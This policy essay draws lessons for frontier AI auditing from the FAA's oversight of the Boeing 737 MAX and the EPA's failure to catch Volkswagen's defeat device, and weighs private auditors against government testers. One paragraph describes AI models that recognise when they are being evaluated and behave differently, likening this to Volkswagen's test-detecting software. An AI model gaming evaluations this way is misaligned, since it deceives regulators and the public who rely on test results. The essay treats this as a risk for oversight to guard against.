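Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected the plane's stability, and had let it act on a single sensor's reading.

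The FAA allows some Boeing employees to certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. It first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing this arrangement had 47 staff. Only 25 of them were engineers or technical project managers, and they oversaw 1,500 Boeing employees who did most of the certification work, or 60 employees for each technical official.

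The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify which changes to the older 737 were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the agency didn't focus on it. When Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, the FAA's test pilots knew, but Boeing downplayed the change in briefings to other officials. This resembles the information capture that worries critics of AI regulation, and it happened at an agency with decades of experience.

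Boeing also kept some facts to itself. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The *Final Committee Report*, written in 2020 by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, found no evidence that any of the four Boeing representatives who knew of this test told the FAA. The rules didn't require Boeing to disclose the test.

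The FAA had enough legal authority over the Boeing 737 MAX. It could refuse to certify the aircraft, and it grounded the whole fleet three days after the second crash, though China, the EU and Canada acted first. But it lacked some of the information it needed, because Boeing withheld a simulator result and gave it an incomplete safety assessment.

The most serious failure was in technical judgement, which the FAA had left largely to Boeing employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An audit that checked only whether they had followed the process would therefore have missed this failure.

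The FAA had engineers who could understand MCAS. After the first crash, they examined it in detail and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood it from Boeing's safety assessment. Their report was still with FAA management when the second aircraft crashed. The House committee also describes managers who overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request. More engineers would have helped only if they had examined MCAS themselves and their managers had listened.

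The FAA has struggled to fix these weaknesses. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX. The DOT OIG report *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) found those processes ineffective.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

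The EPA tests a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory. The driver follows a set pattern of speeds, published in federal regulations so that any laboratory can reproduce it. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised these tests and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving the software turned key parts of them off, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. The software was in cars from [model years 2009 to 2015], according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

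Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring what Volkswagen's cars emitted on the road. Volkswagen denied the allegations for more than a year, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and California demanded an explanation, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

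The EPA had plenty of authority, and by January 2017 the US case had cost Volkswagen $4.3 billion in penalties. The agency's access was incomplete, because Volkswagen broke a rule requiring it to disclose the software it used to cheat emissions tests. But the EPA had the cars in its own laboratory, and the EPA inspector general's report *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes a competent staff with low turnover and an accredited laboratory. The inspector general examined the agency after the scandal, so the report is weaker evidence about the earlier years.

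The test was the main failure. The EPA had relied entirely on standard driving patterns to check manufacturers' results, and it had no way to detect software designed to recognise those patterns. It said that diesel cars were too small a share of the market to justify extra scrutiny. That was a weak excuse, because the EPA had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since 1973, and Volkswagen itself had failed to disclose two in 1974. The agency could therefore have anticipated that a dishonest company would exploit a test it knew in advance.

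The EPA then began to vary its driving patterns and to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. By January 2017 it had accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device too.

European regulators had even less chance of catching Volkswagen. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016), a carmaker could have a car approved by any one of 28 national authorities and then sell it throughout the EU. Tests often took place in the company's own laboratory, and the firms that witnessed them were paid for the work. The EU had banned defeat devices since 2007, but the group found that none of the authorities that answered a parliamentary inquiry had enforced the ban. The European Commission can now test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties, according to the European Court of Auditors. The auditors still warn that manufacturers may find ways around the new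 tests and that high costs may limit independent testing (*EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*).

AI models that recognise when someone is evaluating them create a similar problem, though a model might learn to do this without any engineer intending it. Regulators can borrow the EPA's remedy by varying their tests and comparing the results with how the model behaves in ordinary use. The West Virginia researchers needed only cars and measuring equipment, but a regulator needs a company's logs to see how it uses a model internally, so better testing would also require better access.

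### Private auditors or government testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors under public supervision, which would spare governments from supplying all the expertise themselves. A company may look for a lenient auditor, as European carmakers could look for a lenient authority, so the paper recommends standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

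In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) questions whether AI needs a market for private auditors. Khan analyses an OpenAI proposal that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. There is also no established pool of qualified auditors to hire, so government testers could start sooner. They also would not depend on the developer for their fees, and could work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

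Estimates from Stein and colleagues give a rough idea of how many staff a government would need for this. Expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour could take 10 to 100 person-months per model, and tests using deeper access could take another 10 to 100. If five developers each released four major models a year, this testing would take 400 to 4,000 person-months, or about 33 to 333 full-time staff. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is within that range. Testing every update and internal model as well would take more staff, and Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private auditors might then be reasonable.

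Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because running tests takes much less of it than training a model. Khan considers a budget of $100 million a year, several times what CAISI has now, and expects the harder problems to be hiring scarce experts and setting up classified computing facilities.

Government testing seems the better choice for the most dangerous capabilities while there are so few developers. Private auditors could check a company's security procedures and run standard benchmarks, which is close to the division Stein and colleagues recommend. The Boeing case supports Khan's worry about independence, since 39% of the Boeing representatives who answered a 2016 company survey reported "undue pressure". It also shows that an understaffed public regulator may gradually give the work back to the company.

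Government testers also need the power to act on what they find. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, which would be more likely when the agency was busy. Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. This would give the government authority like the FAA had over the 737 MAX, but the government would still need enough engineers to avoid depending on the developer's judgement.

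### Why supervising auditors takes skill

The figure of "under 30" staff for company accounts in Stein and colleagues' table understates how many people it takes to supervise private auditors. It counts only the officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission who help appoint the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and approve its budget. It leaves out the PCAOB's own staff, who do the supervising.

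A supervisor can check an auditor's qualifications and paperwork, but it can find out what the auditor missed only by repeating some of the tests. The same applies to supervising the licensed regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose. Suppose private auditors carry out 40 audits a year and miss a serious fault in four of them, and the government re-examines ten of the 40 models at random. If its testers find every serious fault in those ten models, they have a 70% chance of exposing at least one of the bad audits. If they find only 22% of faults, the average for the hardest type of model in AuditBench, the chance falls to about 20%, so an unskilled supervisor would usually conclude, wrongly, that all the auditors were doing well.

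Someone also has to decide what the auditors should measure. Khan points out that whoever defines a benchmark for dangerous AI defines what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop such measures with the developers and use data the developers supply. Without its own experts, CAISI could fail to notice a risk missing from the measures, much as the FAA failed to notice that MCAS was missing from Boeing's list of significant changes.

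### Where the comparison fails

AI models change much faster than aircraft. The FAA lost track of an important change to the 737 MAX, even though the plane was the thirteenth version of a half-century-old design. An AI developer may release several models a year and keep adjusting them between releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests continuous automated monitoring, with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. This should help, but the monitoring software needs its own checks.

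AI models are also less predictable. Engineers designed MCAS, so once investigators knew about it, they could explain why it had pushed the nose down. Volkswagen's cheat was also a program somebody had written. Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour line by line, so an auditor who finds a dangerous answer may be unable to say what caused it or when it will happen again. Aviation inspectors have more than 300 international technical standards to guide them, while methods for testing frontier AI are still developing. An AI regulator with the FAA's budget and powers would therefore probably provide less assurance than the FAA does.

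AI models are easy to copy, which gives regulators some advantages. They can run thousands of tests at once on identical copies, including the kind of test that would destroy an aircraft, and the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at the same time. The 737 MAX fleet, by contrast, was still grounded 18 months after the second crash.

Copying makes open-weight models harder to regulate, because a regulator can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded the way it can ground aircraft. Khan notes that a developer can't observe incidents involving those copies, so a duty to report incidents has little effect on open models. Testing before release therefore matters even more for these models than for aircraft.
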